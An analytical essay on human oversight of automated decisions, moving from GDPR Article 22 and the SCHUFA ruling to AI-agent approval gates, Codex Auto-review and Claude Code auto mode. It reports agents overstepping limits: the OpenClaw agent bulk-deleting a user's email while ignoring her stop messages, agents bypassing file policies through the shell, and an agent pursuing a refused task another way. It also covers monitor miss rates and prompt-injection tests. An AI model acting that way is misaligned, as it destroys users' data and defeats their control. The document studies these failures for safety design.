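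The court checked three conditions, and it applied all of them to the score instead of the refusal:

- *There is a decision.* The GDPR doesn't define the word. The court read it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.
- *It is solely automated.* Software had produced the score from personal data.
- *It has a significant effect.* The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

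The court therefore never had to ask whether anyone at the lender had thought about OQ's application. It also had a practical reason to look at the score. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation, and the lender generally couldn't, because it wouldn't have the information. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

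Under Baum and Laux's causal test, an employee who must sign off every loan is in the loop for the loan but not for the score. They say their analysis cannot settle whether a score legally counts as a decision. The outcome of the SCHUFA case depended on that question, and the employee's signature would not have changed the outcome.

The court set no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Its phrase "almost all cases" suggests looking at the pattern across many applications. But if a lender refuses 97 of 100 low-scoring applicants, its employees may have carelessly followed the score, or they may have checked each file and found the score was right. The judgment treats both cases alike, which makes sense if the aim is to let applicants find out how SCHUFA calculated their scores.

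The reasoning could extend well beyond credit. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out that AI systems, like credit agencies, often prepare decisions for others to make, as DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports. If a recruiter interviews only the ten applicants whom a program ranks highest, the ranking may already amount to a decision to reject the applicant in eleventh place.

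### Two jobs for a person

Human involvement before a decision determines whether Article 22 applies. A bank could run automatic checks for missing data, implausible incomes and discrimination, and its refusals would still be solely automated. If an employee with a real say makes the decision, the refusal falls outside the article, even if she makes more mistakes than the software would. The score may still fall under it, as OQ's did. If the bank later replaces the employee with a more accurate model, its refusals fall under the ban again.

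Article 22 gives companies a reason to add a person for appearances. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser distinguish apparent from actual human involvement and ask whether it matters if people only seem to be in the loop. A bank could use apparent involvement to avoid Article 22's limits on solely automated decisions, if nobody checked whether the person had any real influence.

Human intervention after a decision is a safeguard for the person affected. When a company relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision, Article 22(3) gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide the same rights.

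A spending filter checks every refund before the money moves, but a person reviews an automated loan refusal only after it is made, and only if the applicant asks. In effect, the applicant escalates the case herself, as a trigger rule would in an AI agent. She may also know things that no rule could check, for example that an unpaid bill belongs to someone else with the same name. Australia's seventh guardrail, on challenging results, is the closest to this arrangement, rather than the fifth, on human control.

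So neither job is to filter outputs. Still, the judgment gives some support to calling a human check a type of guardrail in the broad sense. It lists sound statistical procedures, technical steps to reduce errors, and human intervention among the measures that an authorising law must include. All are "suitable measures" to safeguard the person's rights, though only human intervention gives that person someone to argue with.

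The SCHUFA ruling also makes it less clear which person she should argue with. Article 22(3) refers to human intervention by the "controller", the organisation responsible for the data processing, which for the score is SCHUFA. An employee there could correct a wrong entry, but granting the loan is up to the lender, whose employee could not explain the score. Someone in OQ's position might need to speak to both.

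The text of Article 22 may change. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, objects that the European Commission wants to drop the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. A draft compromise among the member states appeared to remove that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states have since agreed on a negotiating position, but that the European Parliament does not expect to settle its own until February 2027. Credit scoring is also a high-risk use under the AI Act (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026), so new scoring systems will need human oversight once Article 14 of that Act applies.

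### How much involvement is enough

Article 22 doesn't specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Two later texts go further.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, and its rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which includes credit scoring. For most significant decisions, including those on ordinary loans, the Act replaces a ban on solely automated decisions with safeguards. Companies must inform the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

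California's privacy regulator is more specific about what the person must do. Its regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. To count as involved, a human reviewer must:

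- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse that output, along with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A business whose reviewers meet this test escapes the duties that come with the technology, which include giving notice and usually letting people opt out. A business whose reviewers don't meet it can often avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. California therefore gives human involvement the same two jobs as the GDPR. (Many loans will fall outside these rules, because California's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers. The definition may matter more in hiring.)

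Unlike Article 14, the second Californian condition concerns what the reviewer actually does, so an employee who approves everything unread would fail it.

The tests can give different results for the same employee. Suppose she reads the payslips and bank statements of 100 low-scoring applicants, as well as their scores, and refuses 97. By California's definition, she is involved in every decision. Under the UK test, her reading would probably count towards human involvement and the score's influence would count against it. Under the SCHUFA ruling, her reading might not matter, because a score that determines almost every outcome can itself be an automated decision.

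### Roles that a filter doesn't fill

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles that a person can have in an automated decision and notes that several have nothing to do with accuracy. A regulator might even require a person knowing that this will make the system perform worse. If a person were only a slower kind of filter, lawmakers would have little reason to require one, because they could set a maximum error rate and let companies choose how to meet it. The examples and the last column below apply the paper's list to a loan refusal.

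| Role | What the person might do | Could software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Notice that a debt belongs to someone else | Often |
| Resilience | Take over when the scoring system fails | Partly, with a backup system |
| Justification | Give the applicant reasons that she can answer | Partly |
| Dignity | Consider her as a person | Disputed |
| Accountability | Answer for the refusal | No |
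| Stand-in | Show that the bank has "done something" | Yes, for example with a certificate |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Yes, with a timed delay |
| Warm body | Keep a job | No |
| Interface | Connect the applicant with the system | Partly |

Correcting errors is the human role closest to a guardrail's. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. An audit found that 93% of these automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of the findings a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap isn't an exact measure of the reviewers' contribution. A 44% error rate is terrible for a safeguard, yet the state settled a lawsuit by promising to involve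 a person in every fraud finding.

Friction is a weaker argument for human involvement than it seems. Crootof and colleagues suggest that requiring human approval for each trade could slow down high-frequency trading. A compulsory delay would also slow it down, and it would not shorten over time, whereas a human approver might get bored and start approving faster.

How well a person can justify a decision depends on what they know about it. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered far more. A human explanation could therefore make a refusal easier to accept even if it were wrong. An employee of the lender could have told OQ that her score was too low, which she already knew, but not why.

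Protecting dignity is the hardest role to assign to software. Crootof and colleagues describe a weak and a strong form of the argument that dignity requires a human decision-maker. In the weak form, the human matters because they can take individual circumstances into account or let the applicant object, so software that did these things equally well would be enough. In the strong form, letting a machine make an important decision about someone treats that person as an object, however good the decision is.

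Brennan-Marquez and Henderson make a related argument, discussed in a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell. They argue that judgement in a liberal democracy requires "role-reversibility", roughly meaning that those who judge must also be open to judgement. Unlike a loan officer, a scoring model cannot be turned down for a loan, so making it more accurate would not answer this objection.

The law professor Tal Zarsky, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, calls the strict view that dignity requires a human decision-maker "anachronistic". It is also hard to see how an applicant's dignity benefits when an employee clicks "refuse" without opening the file.

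### Judging a check by the harm it prevents

One reply is that a safety control should be judged by the harm it prevents. KMWorld's *Humans in Loops Flows and Dialogues* argues against putting a person in the loop where she makes the system less accurate. It cites research by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in which AI detected fake hotel reviews substantially better alone than with human help. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses four applicants in a hundred, and adding an employee raises this to six. Two more people go without a loan, and the employee's involvement might reasonably not matter to them.

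This is a good reply to anyone who defends the employee as a *safety* measure. It doesn't defeat the strong dignity argument that a human decision is worth some loss of accuracy. It also doesn't show that the bank may replace her, because an applicant's right to human intervention under Article 22 doesn't depend on whether people make fewer mistakes than software.

A human check can be a guardrail and still fill the other roles on the list. An employee who spots the other person's debt protects the applicant from a wrong refusal, and she may show respect and give reasons at the same time. A filter that took over the protective role would leave the others unfilled. But if she can't change the result and only signs the letter or calms the applicant down, she isn't a guardrail even in the broad sense.

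### The person who takes the blame

A person can also be held accountable, which software cannot, but companies can abuse this by putting someone in the loop mainly to take the blame. The researcher M. C. Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, which Crootof and colleagues quote, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects both the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it, who may have been better placed to prevent the harm.

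Crootof and colleagues describe the August 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John McCain* and another ship, in which ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and let sailors at different stations transfer the steering without realising it. The notice showing which station was steering was so small that neither helmsman saw it was the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

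Crootof and colleagues accept that a person can still legitimately be held responsible for a decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. California's definition of human involvement covers the first three, at least roughly, but sets no minimum time. A lender could give a trained employee full authority and complete files but only ninety seconds for each, and still name her as the person responsible for every refusal.

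## The OpenClaw inbox deletion and an approval rule that was only an instruction

A person can have the right to approve an agent's actions but no way to block them. This happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, when she was using OpenClaw with her own email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that takes orders through chat apps and runs commands on the user's computer.

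Willison (2026), a software blogger, reproduced two of Yue's posts. She had asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on what she called her toy inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, OpenClaw replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary. By Yue's account, the compaction lost her instruction, and the agent began deleting mail.

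Yue's screenshot of the chat shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed all the processes there.

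In a later message, the agent said it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds of emails. Some of that mail was probably recoverable, since email services usually keep trashed messages for a while. Sent messages are harder to undo. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* cites a Bloomberg report that another user's OpenClaw agent sent over 500 unwanted messages from his iMessage account.

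### What rests on Yue's account alone

The screenshot is evidence of the commands and the ignored messages, but the explanation that compaction removed the rule is Yue's own. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists a single news article about the case, and the text of the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* is marked as AI-generated, so neither adds independent evidence.

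Yue was not sure she had the full explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to someone who suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. She said she had deleted all such instructions that she could find but might have missed one, and called this "the part I haven't figured out yet". Her doubt is reasonable, because losing the words "don't action" would remove a prohibition but doesn't fully explain why an agent that was supposed to make suggestions started deleting emails.

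The agent's own explanation is weak evidence about whether compaction removed Yue's rule. When she asked whether it remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Taken literally, that contradicts the compaction explanation, but her question had just restated the rule, and a language model can easily say it remembers something it has only just read. OpenClaw stores session transcripts on the host machine, and those could probably show whether the rule was still in the model's context when the deletions began.

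### Why "STOP OPENCLAW" didn't stop it

OpenClaw did have a stop command that worked from the chat. Software compared each incoming message with a short list of phrases and aborted the run if one matched, without leaving the choice to the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from the same week, shows that the list had until then consisted of the command `/stop` and six single words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The whole message had to match, ignoring capitalization, so "STOP OPENCLAW" did not. If Yue was running a version with this list, "STOP" alone should have ended the run.

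The change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" as stop phrases. Its tests still required that "do not do that" *not* stop the agent, but the release notes from OpenClaw (2026) list that phrase as a trigger too. An Openclaw Newsletter covered the release on 25 February, two days after Yue's posts. The release notes don't mention her, but all three of her commands became stop phrases within days, so a connection seems very likely.

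According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, a later help page, a message that matches no phrase and is sent during a run "steers" the model at its next step by default. If this was also the default in February, Yue's orders to stop reached the model as further conversation, which it could follow or ignore. She was trying to act as a supervisor on the loop, but she was using the same channel in which her first instruction had already failed. She was able to stop the run only at the Mac mini.

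### A loop that existed only in the prompt

No software outside the model enforced Yue's rule that the agent propose deletions and wait for her decision. The arrangement looked like an approval gate, but the model decided what to delete, and if Yue did nothing, the deletions went ahead.

Yue wasn't in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, even on the toy inbox. The agent had waited for her approval there for weeks, but it could have deleted mail without it. As long as a model follows an approval rule, it looks the same to the user as a gate that holds commands. Her testing gave her evidence about how the model behaved in a small inbox, and she later said it had made her overconfident.

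Yue took the blame, calling it a "rookie mistake". In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) asks whether responsibility lies with the user, the developer or a lack of regulation. He quotes Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, who uses "accountability laundering" for companies' habit of blaming the algorithm. Here, the user blamed herself before any company had to answer. The AI Incident Database lists her as both a deployer of the system and someone it harmed. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had given users some warning by saying that the tool was unfinished, but he and his fellow developers also chose which messages would stop it.

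### Instructed and enforced checks

A check is *instructed* if it works only when the model follows a rule in its instructions. A check is *enforced* if software outside the model holds or blocks the action, whatever the model does. If the action would still be stopped had the model never read the rule, the check is enforced.

This distinction cuts across the one between human and automatic checks, as these versions of an inbox rule illustrate.

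| | Instructed | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| A person should decide | The prompt contains "Don't delete anything until I tell you to" | Software holds each delete command until the user approves it |
| A fixed limit should decide | The prompt contains "Never delete more than ten emails a day" | The mail service rejects the eleventh deletion |

In both instructed versions, the check happens only if the model follows the instruction. The ten-email limit is as vulnerable to compaction as Yue's approval rule was, even though the limit involves no human.

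The word "guardrail" doesn't separate the two columns either. Ahmed calls Yue's instructions "guardrail prompts". Three weeks before the incident, OpenClaw (2026) announced "system prompt safety guardrails" in its release notes, meaning instructions in the standing text that the model receives before a conversation. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), dated 18 January, also uses "guardrail" for an enforced check, under which a command runs on the host only if the tool's policy and a list of allowed commands both allow it and, optionally, the user approves it. If the approval window isn't available, the software refuses the command by default.

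So an enforced gate like those in the developer toolkits already existed when Yue wrote her rule in the chat. Her settings are not public, but the gate was presumably off or set to allow the agent's mail commands, since the agent was running them on her machine. By May, OpenClaw's documentation described running commands without approval as the default for a single trusted user and called this "intentional UX" (user experience), not a vulnerability.

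An instruction can still be useful because it takes seconds to write and can cover things that software can't easily test, such as "ask me first if the email looks personal". With an enforced check, someone has to define the action it should catch. For example, if Yue had put her whole mail program on the list of allowed commands, the gate could have let both searches and deletions through.

After the incident, the agent reported that it had written a "hard rule" into its memory to show the plan, get explicit approval, and then execute. If OpenClaw loads that memory into every session, the rule should survive compaction better than a chat message. But it is still an instruction, so the model could read it and delete the mail anyway.

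### 290 reports of damaged files

Yue's case alone would be weak evidence, but users have reported many similar failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of AI agents misusing file access, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. The researchers classified 100 by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output. They counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses not shown to cause harm.

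In 56 reports the model didn't follow the user's explicit instructions. It ignored them in 38 of these, including one where an agent explained that it would concentrate on the problem and "skip the step of checking the rules". In 28 of the 56, the instructions had dropped out of the model's working text, for instance through compaction. At least ten reports involved both. A more obedient model might ignore fewer rules, but it can't obey a rule it no longer has. Moving the rule to permanent memory addresses the lost instructions but not the ignored ones.

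Enforced checks failed too. Zhong and colleagues attribute 147 reports to failures of three kinds of guardrail:

- *Policies on built-in tools* control the agent's own functions for reading and writing files. In 77 reports, the shell, which runs arbitrary commands, offered a way round them. An agent that couldn't read a file with the built-in tool could print it with the shell command `cat`.
- *Filters on shell commands* look at the text of a command, not its effect. A filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, misses `find -delete` and Python's `os.remove`.
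- *Sandboxes* often blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, so users turned them off. A sandbox that stayed on still left the files inside it exposed.

Like the purchasing company's gate, these checks cover only the routes on which someone has placed them.

Human review of the agent's actions was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give users enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

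The agent software contributed to 218 reports and the model to 168, again with overlaps. These totals don't show how often agents cause damage, because people don't file reports when an agent completes a task correctly. They may also exaggerate the software's share, since 205 of the reports came from GitHub, where people report software problems. The finding that each type of check fails in practice is more reliable than the ranking.

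Zhong and colleagues propose enforcing approval at a later point. Their file system, YoloFS, lets an agent change files freely but keeps the changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can't accept its own changes, but it can inspect them. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes still needed the user's approval. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before letting an agent open sensitive files. The same approach might have worked for Yue's inbox, where the agent could have prepared every deletion and left her to confirm one list.

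### How practitioners handle permission requests

Enforced approval still depends on what people do when a request arrives. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Just under half of those 107 said they read requests carefully. A third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Yue's confidence grew in much the same way, though she was relying on an instruction and this interviewee was answering real approval requests.

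People were more careful with some requests than others. About 77% checked more closely when an agent requested permission to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. 59% would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, and 23% would never let it delete files. Yue had given her agent access to her email and the ability to delete it.

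Half the respondents set limits before the agent starts, which Salerno and colleagues describe as guardrails set through "configuration or skills". A configuration setting can make software block a folder, but a skill is typically a file of written instructions for the model, and Yue's approval rule was also only an instruction. The figure therefore doesn't show how many respondents have limits that would hold even if the model disregarded them.

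All these answers are self-reports from volunteers recruited largely through professional contacts and social media, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. Also, 73% of survey respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, while almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none.

Refusing an agent's request may not stop it from pursuing the same task another way. One interviewee, who was using OpenAI's Codex in a mode that asked for permission, refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but carried on with the task, apparently by another route. This doesn't prove that it broke a rule, since agents are meant to look for alternatives when a step fails. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. For instance, refusing to let an agent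 open a password file stops that one request. If the user also means that the agent should not get the password any other way, that wider ban is only an instruction unless software blocks the other routes too.

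## Coding agents in which a model replaced the human approver

A coding agent writes and runs software for a developer, who traditionally controls it through an approval gate. In its default mode, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit those in a designated folder, and run local commands inside a sandbox. It pauses for the user's approval before leaving the sandbox, for instance to download something. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file edit and shell command. In 2026 both companies began letting a second model answer these requests.

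A model replaced the human approver partly because approval requests drove users to less safe arrangements. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, some users switched to a mode with no sandbox. A "sizable minority" wrote a standing rule that allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything. Others approved commands they didn't fully understand.

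### The same gate with a different reviewer

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox and the rules about what needs approval stay the same. OpenAI says a single setting selects the reviewer, either `user` (the default) or `auto_review`.

Suppose a developer asks Codex to add a chart to a program, and Codex needs to download a charting library. With Auto-review on, the request goes through these steps:

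1. The sandbox doesn't allow the download, so Codex requests approval for that command.
2. Software sends the request to the reviewer, a second Codex agent whose only job is to decide whether the action should run.
3. The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact command. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning.
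4. The reviewer approves or refuses and gives a reason. It weighs the possible damage against what the user asked for, so it can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested.
5. If the reviewer approves, the download runs. If it refuses, Codex receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way or ask the user, and not to pursue the same result by a workaround.

That last instruction might have helped Salerno and colleagues' interviewee, whose refusals Codex apparently worked around. The agent could ignore the instruction, but software backs it up by ending the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

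### What happened to 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of Codex's use inside OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Codex took or requested an action | 10,000 |
| The action stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval | 9,280 |
| The action reached the gate | 720 |
| The reviewer approved it | 713 |
| The reviewer refused it | 7 |
| After a refusal, Codex continued by a safer route | 4 |
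| After a refusal, Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With Auto-review, Codex interrupted its users three times, instead of the 720 times it would have with manual approval. This 240-fold reduction is consistent with OpenAI's general estimate of roughly 200-fold.

The sandbox handled most actions, letting 9,280 run without review. If Codex had ruined files in its own folder, neither a human nor a model approver could have blocked it.

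The snapshot also doesn't show whether the 713 approvals were right. A reviewer that approved everything would have approved 720, only seven more. OpenAI checked the reviewer's approval rate on requests that users had already approved, so a refusal counted as friction even if the user should have refused too.

OpenAI tested the reviewer's safety on artificial cases because dangerous requests are rare in its own traffic. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent went dangerously beyond what the user wanted, and 99.3% in tests of *prompt injection*, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads.

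### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its classifier, a separate model that reviews actions before they run, as "a substitute for a human approver". Auto mode doesn't need a sandbox, so it has to sort actions in another way. Anthropic documents the order:

1. Rules written by the user or an administrator come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule sends it to a person, and an allow rule lets it through. Claude Code suspends allow rules that are broad enough to permit any program, such as one covering all Python commands.
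2. Reading files and editing those in the project folder mostly need no review.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.

The classifier blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, affect systems it has no reason to trust, or seem to follow from hostile text. By default, it blocks running code straight from the internet, releasing software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk and overwriting a project's shared history. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program). Claude lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete those that match a pattern. The classifier should block this, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer.

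The review has two stages. The first quickly answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the case and decides. In Anthropic's tests in March, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the two together blocked only 0.4%. But the two together also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone, because the second stage cleared some actions that the first had rightly flagged. With so few cases, the true miss rates could be much higher or lower.

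### Blocks that the user can lift, and blocks that she can't

A specific request lifts most of the classifier's blocks. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise overwriting a branch's history, but "force-push this branch" does.

Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, whatever the user writes in the conversation. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

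These rules are written in ordinary prose that a model interprets, so "never" describes the intended behavior but doesn't guarantee it. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which ordinary software applies before the classifier is involved. Rules applied this way are strict but literal, so an ask rule for commands that start with `git push` misses the same command with an option placed between the two words.

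Summer Yue's instruction "don't action until I tell you to" would have had more force in auto mode than it had in OpenClaw, because it wouldn't have depended on the agent's obedience alone. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier treats this as grounds for blocking, and Claude can't lift the ban by deciding that its condition has been met. But the classifier finds the rule by rereading the conversation, so compaction can still remove it. Here too, Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

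After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the waiting action. Users can't change either limit. Unattended runs have no user to ask. In March, they ended when they reached either limit, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code refuses the action and lets Claude continue the task.

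### From an option to the default

Auto mode began as a research preview on Anthropic's Team plan. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic supported the change partly with a study in which 1,053 paid testers missed most dangerous commands. According to *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026), version 2.1.283 had made auto mode the general default by 28 September. Anthropic's documentation now confirms this for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and cloud provider. On 22 October the company announced that most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would make the same change the next week.

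Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode. In recent versions, automated runs do too, unless someone chooses otherwise. Administrators can also turn auto mode off.

In Codex, by contrast, a person is the reviewer unless someone changes the setting. By the end of April, most of OpenAI staff's use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text processed, went through Auto-review instead. OpenAI also lists Auto-review among its controls for long-running agents in *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*.

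### Why neither company promises safety

Trębacz and colleagues don't expect "this class of system to become a source of deterministic guarantees". Users can predict what a deterministic control will block. For example, a sandbox without network access blocks every download, including harmless ones. A model can tell a harmless download from a dangerous one, but it will sometimes be wrong, and nobody can list its mistakes in advance.

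The caution also covers agents that deliberately hide their aims. Such an agent could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. Codex therefore still needs the sandbox, whose limits the user controls (Bolin, 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox*). Anthropic similarly recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

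Anthropic commissioned a comparison of the two products from the testing firm Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on versions from July 2026. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. This gap is limited evidence about the two reviewers, because the models differed widely even with the protections off, when 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex's protections removed more than two-thirds of the successful attacks, while auto mode had almost none to remove. OpenAI has also updated Auto-review since the test.

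### Atari games and a person who retired after four hours

Researchers had replaced a human blocker with a model nine years earlier. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn by trial and error without ever making a catastrophic mistake. They used three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe.

For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame as an agent played a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. Once it did this well enough, the person left and the Blocker supervised another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

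| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, so even the fifty-fold reduction in Road Runner was large, but it fell short of Saunders and colleagues' goal of zero.

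The Blocker also had to stay on permanently. When the researchers penalised catastrophes without blocking them, the agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, an agent would learn to avoid the forbidden zone, forget that entering it was penalised, and enter it again.

In Pong, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe by several agents other than the one it had watched, including one previously trained with rewards for entering the forbidden zone. Its performance depended on the quality of its training examples. An early Blocker for Road Runner worked at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate had climbed almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in its 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

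Saunders and colleagues also calculated how much human work the method needs. The time a person must spend watching is

*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*,

where *t* is the time per observation, *ρ* is the number of observations for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and *N* is the number of catastrophes that the classifier needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. If the agent had already been well behaved and attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. The safer the agent, the longer a person has to watch it before a classifier can learn from her.

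Coding agents have the same problem. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, 7 refusals in 10,000 actions, a person would have to watch about 171,000 actions to collect 120 refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by using general language models as reviewers, which apply written rules, so nobody has to demonstrate each kind of mistake. Unlike the Blocker, these reviewers therefore don't copy a particular person's judgement.

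In robotics, *UniIntervene++* (2026) presents a trained system that decides when to interrupt a robot as it learns, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A person can still take over as a last resort.

### Did a human control become a guardrail?

Before Auto-review, the user was in the loop for all 720 requests. Afterwards, a model decided them automatically, as a guardrail in the narrow sense does.

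One can argue that replacing the human approver with a model changed very little. The gate is in the same place and holds the same requests, and the reviewer can still approve or refuse them. If the model counts as a guardrail because it does this job, the user who did it before seems to have been one too. It would be odd if changing a setting from `user` to `auto_review` turned one kind of control into another. Neither the model nor a person gives deterministic guarantees, so the lack of them doesn't separate the two.

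This is right about the gate, which was always a guardrail, like the purchasing company's 5,000-euro rule. The argument is weaker for the decision. A user who approves overwriting a branch's history authorises it, and although she may carelessly misunderstand the command, she knows she is approving it. The classifier can only infer from her earlier messages whether she has already authorised it. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but had wrongly taken something the user said, such as "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), as consent.

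The user also loses some of her power. In Codex, she can approve a refused action for one more try, but the reviewer then checks it again. It treats her approval as further evidence and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. At the manual gate, her approval was final and an action waited until she gave it, whereas the 713 actions the reviewer approved went ahead without her.

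A user who turns the feature on arguably authorises the model's decisions in advance. Baum and Laux would call this anticipatory control, provided she can inspect the results and revise the policy. That description fits fairly well for an administrator who reads the reviewer's refusals and then edits its rules, but not for someone who never noticed that the default had changed.

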